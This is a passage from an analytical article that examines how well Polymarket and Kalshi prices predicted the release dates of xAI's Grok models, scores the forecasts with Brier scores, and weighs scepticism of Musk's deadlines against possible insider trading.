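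The Grok 4 contracts are less informative. Fortune (2025) covered the model's launch on 10 July, 82 days before the earlier of Polymarket's two deadlines, so both contracts had to resolve Yes. Struct lists the known trades in the later contract, which all priced Yes above 99 cents and so don't show what traders expected before the launch. Polymarket also chooses its own deadlines, so a model can easily meet one after missing the date Musk gave.

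### Grok 4.20

Polymarket opened its first contracts on Grok 4.20 on 12 December 2025, with the earliest deadline 19 days away. xAI missed that deadline and both January deadlines. Those three contracts drew about $440,000, more than half of the $844,000 that Accrue's *Grok 4.20 released by...?* reports for all eight contracts in the series.

By about 1 February, traders had a fairly definite idea of when the model would come. *Grok 4.20 released by...?*, a copy of Polymarket's page, shows a 15% chance of release by 14 February, 66% by 28 February, 92% by 31 March and 96% by 20 April. These prices imply a 51% chance of release in the second half of February, 26% in March and only 4% after 20 April. Traders were right at least to expect a release by 20 April, since PolymarketScan's *Grok 4.20 released by January 31?* shows the April contract at 99.9%.

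The 66% came from a contract with only $2,468 in trades. Most people who wanted to bet on February seem to have used another series, which had a contract for each day from 1 to 14 February and two more for an earlier or later release. The volumes for that series in Accrue's *Grok 4.20 released on...?* add up to about $221,000.

### Grok 5

Musk delayed Grok 5 to early 2026 and gave it a 10% chance of reaching human-level intelligence, according to Winsome Marketing's *Elon Musk Delays Grok 5 to 2026, Claims It Might Achieve AGI*. Some traders had apparently bet on a 2025 release. *Grok 5 released by?*, a blog post from the software company Powerdrill, called those bets "pure hopium" and estimated a 65% chance that the model would arrive after March 2026.

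For the contract for 31 December 2025, PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* lists Yes at 0.2%, while ClearMarket lists it at 100%. PolymarketScan's figure matches the outcome, since Grok 5 did not come out in 2025. In September 2026 Musk was still describing it as a future model that might surpass everything then available, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克放话* (2026). Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), but Grok 5 had still not come out by early December.

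The 100% also contradicts the rest of ClearMarket's page. A model that came out by December 2025 would have met the March and June 2026 deadlines too, but the page gives those contracts 0.3% and 6%. The trackers' volumes may be unreliable too. Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* gives a total of $160,000 for three contracts, but that total seems to leave out the March contract. With March included, the three drew about $270,000.

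Little of that money went into the June contract, and its price jumped around. In late April it fell from 13 cents to 9 in about half a day, while Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* recorded only $237 of trading in 24 hours. Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?* (2026) listed it at 10% in mid-May, but trades that Struct lists from the same few days vary much more in price. One person's order for about $140 of Yes shares appears to have used up the cheap offers and pushed the price from 14 cents to 44, which could have looked like a reaction to news about Grok 5. Soon afterwards someone sold at 12.

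### Grok 4.4, the closest match between a target and a price

In April 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.4 would come out in early May and Grok 4.5, a larger model, in late May, but neither came out on schedule. On 9 June Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) had finished training and that the company aimed to release it in mid-June.

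The next day, Polymarket's *Grok 4.4 released by...?* (2026) put the chance of a release by 15 June at 4%, by 30 June at 13% and by 31 July at 67%. Traders therefore thought a release unlikely even if "mid-June" was stretched to the end of the month. Four days later, the three prices were under 1%, 8% and 62%. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched the model as Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The market's rules accepted a successor to Grok 4.4, so traders who had bet against a June release and for a July one were right.

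Traders had good reason to dismiss June after two missed dates in the previous six weeks. But they didn't conclude that the model was in serious trouble, and this is the best evidence that traders can both predict a delay and estimate its length. The evidence comes from a very small market, though, as the July contract had just $508 in trades when its price was 67%.

On 2 September, Musk promised Grok 4.7 in roughly ten days, but it took 19. That delay was much shorter than Grok 3's seven weeks, but it was longer relative to the time he had predicted. Grok 4.7 took 90% longer than he had said, while Grok 3, measured from his first post in July 2024, took 26% longer. Traders who assume that his short-range dates are safer may be mistaken.

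### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast as a fraction, and *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. If the answer is No, a price of 20% scores 0.04 and a price of 60% scores 0.36, so an error three times as large gives a score nine times as high. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

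Six of the Polymarket prices above can be scored, because they date from before the deadline, when the outcome was still in some doubt. They are the three for Grok 4.4 on 10 June, the 6% and 10% for Grok 5 by March and June 2026, and the 96% for Grok 4.20. Their average score is 0.024, which is excellent.

One price, from Kalshi, was much less accurate than the other six. On 3 June 2026, traders there put the chance of Grok 5 arriving before 1 October at 83%, according to ClearMarket. It didn't arrive by then, so the price scores 0.69, and including it makes the average five times as high, at 0.12. The same traders were far too confident about October even though they put the chance of a release before 1 July at only 14%. That 14% was itself more than double Polymarket's 6% that day for practically the same question, which gives an idea of how inaccurate such thinly traded markets can be.

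Using prices from different dates would also change the scores. The robotaxi contract would score 0.0004 at its 2% price, but with hours left it was already clear that Tesla was still admitting only invited riders. A fair test would use prices taken equally far ahead of each deadline, such as one month, but most of these contracts have no known price from that early.

Even a good average would be weak evidence, because the contracts are closely related. Suppose Musk has a 90% chance of missing any given date under one theory and a 70% chance under another. If the misses are independent, five in a row have a 59% chance under the first theory and a 17% chance under the second, so they favor the first by about 3.5 to 1. But if one slow training run caused all five, they amount to a single miss and favor the first theory by only 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1.

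The real contracts are closer to the second case. A model that isn't out by June 2026 wasn't out by March either, so one long delay to Grok 5 decided all three of Polymarket's contracts on it and Kalshi's October contract. The seven prices cover only three models, all from one company whose owner sets the targets.

### Skepticism or inside knowledge

Traders can correctly predict that a model will be late without knowing anything about it, if they distrust all of Musk's dates. Alternatively, some traders may know the real schedule because they work at xAI or have heard from someone who does. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but outsiders wouldn't know why.

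Reporting on suspected insiders has centered on companies other than xAI. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The traders may have had inside knowledge, but they may also have guessed luckily or read public hints carefully, and winning accounts attract more attention than losing ones. More companies are now making sure their rules against trading stocks on confidential information also cover prediction markets.

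There is no known report of insider trading on a Grok contract, and there is less money to be made from one than from an OpenAI contract. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. That is about twelve times what the whole Grok 4.20 series drew. If $140 can triple the price of a Grok 5 share, an xAI employee betting a few thousand dollars would mostly drive up the price of their own shares as they bought them.

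Inside knowledge is also worth much more when it concerns an imminent launch than when it concerns a delay. Someone who knows the exact day can buy that day's contract for perhaps 10 cents and collect a dollar. Someone who knows that a model will be late may have to pay 90 cents for No, for a gain of 11%, and the purchase looks like one by an ordinary skeptic. Trading records are therefore unlikely to reveal whether insiders helped keep Yes prices low before a missed deadline.

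A sudden rise before a launch would be easier to spot. On 8 July 2026, the day Grok 4.5 came out, the contract for a release by 17 July stood at 100 cents, up from about 83 cents a day earlier, according to Orrery's *Grok 4.4 released by July 17?*. A buyer who knew the date could have bought the day before and gained about 20%. Heavy insider trading would probably have already removed most of that profit.
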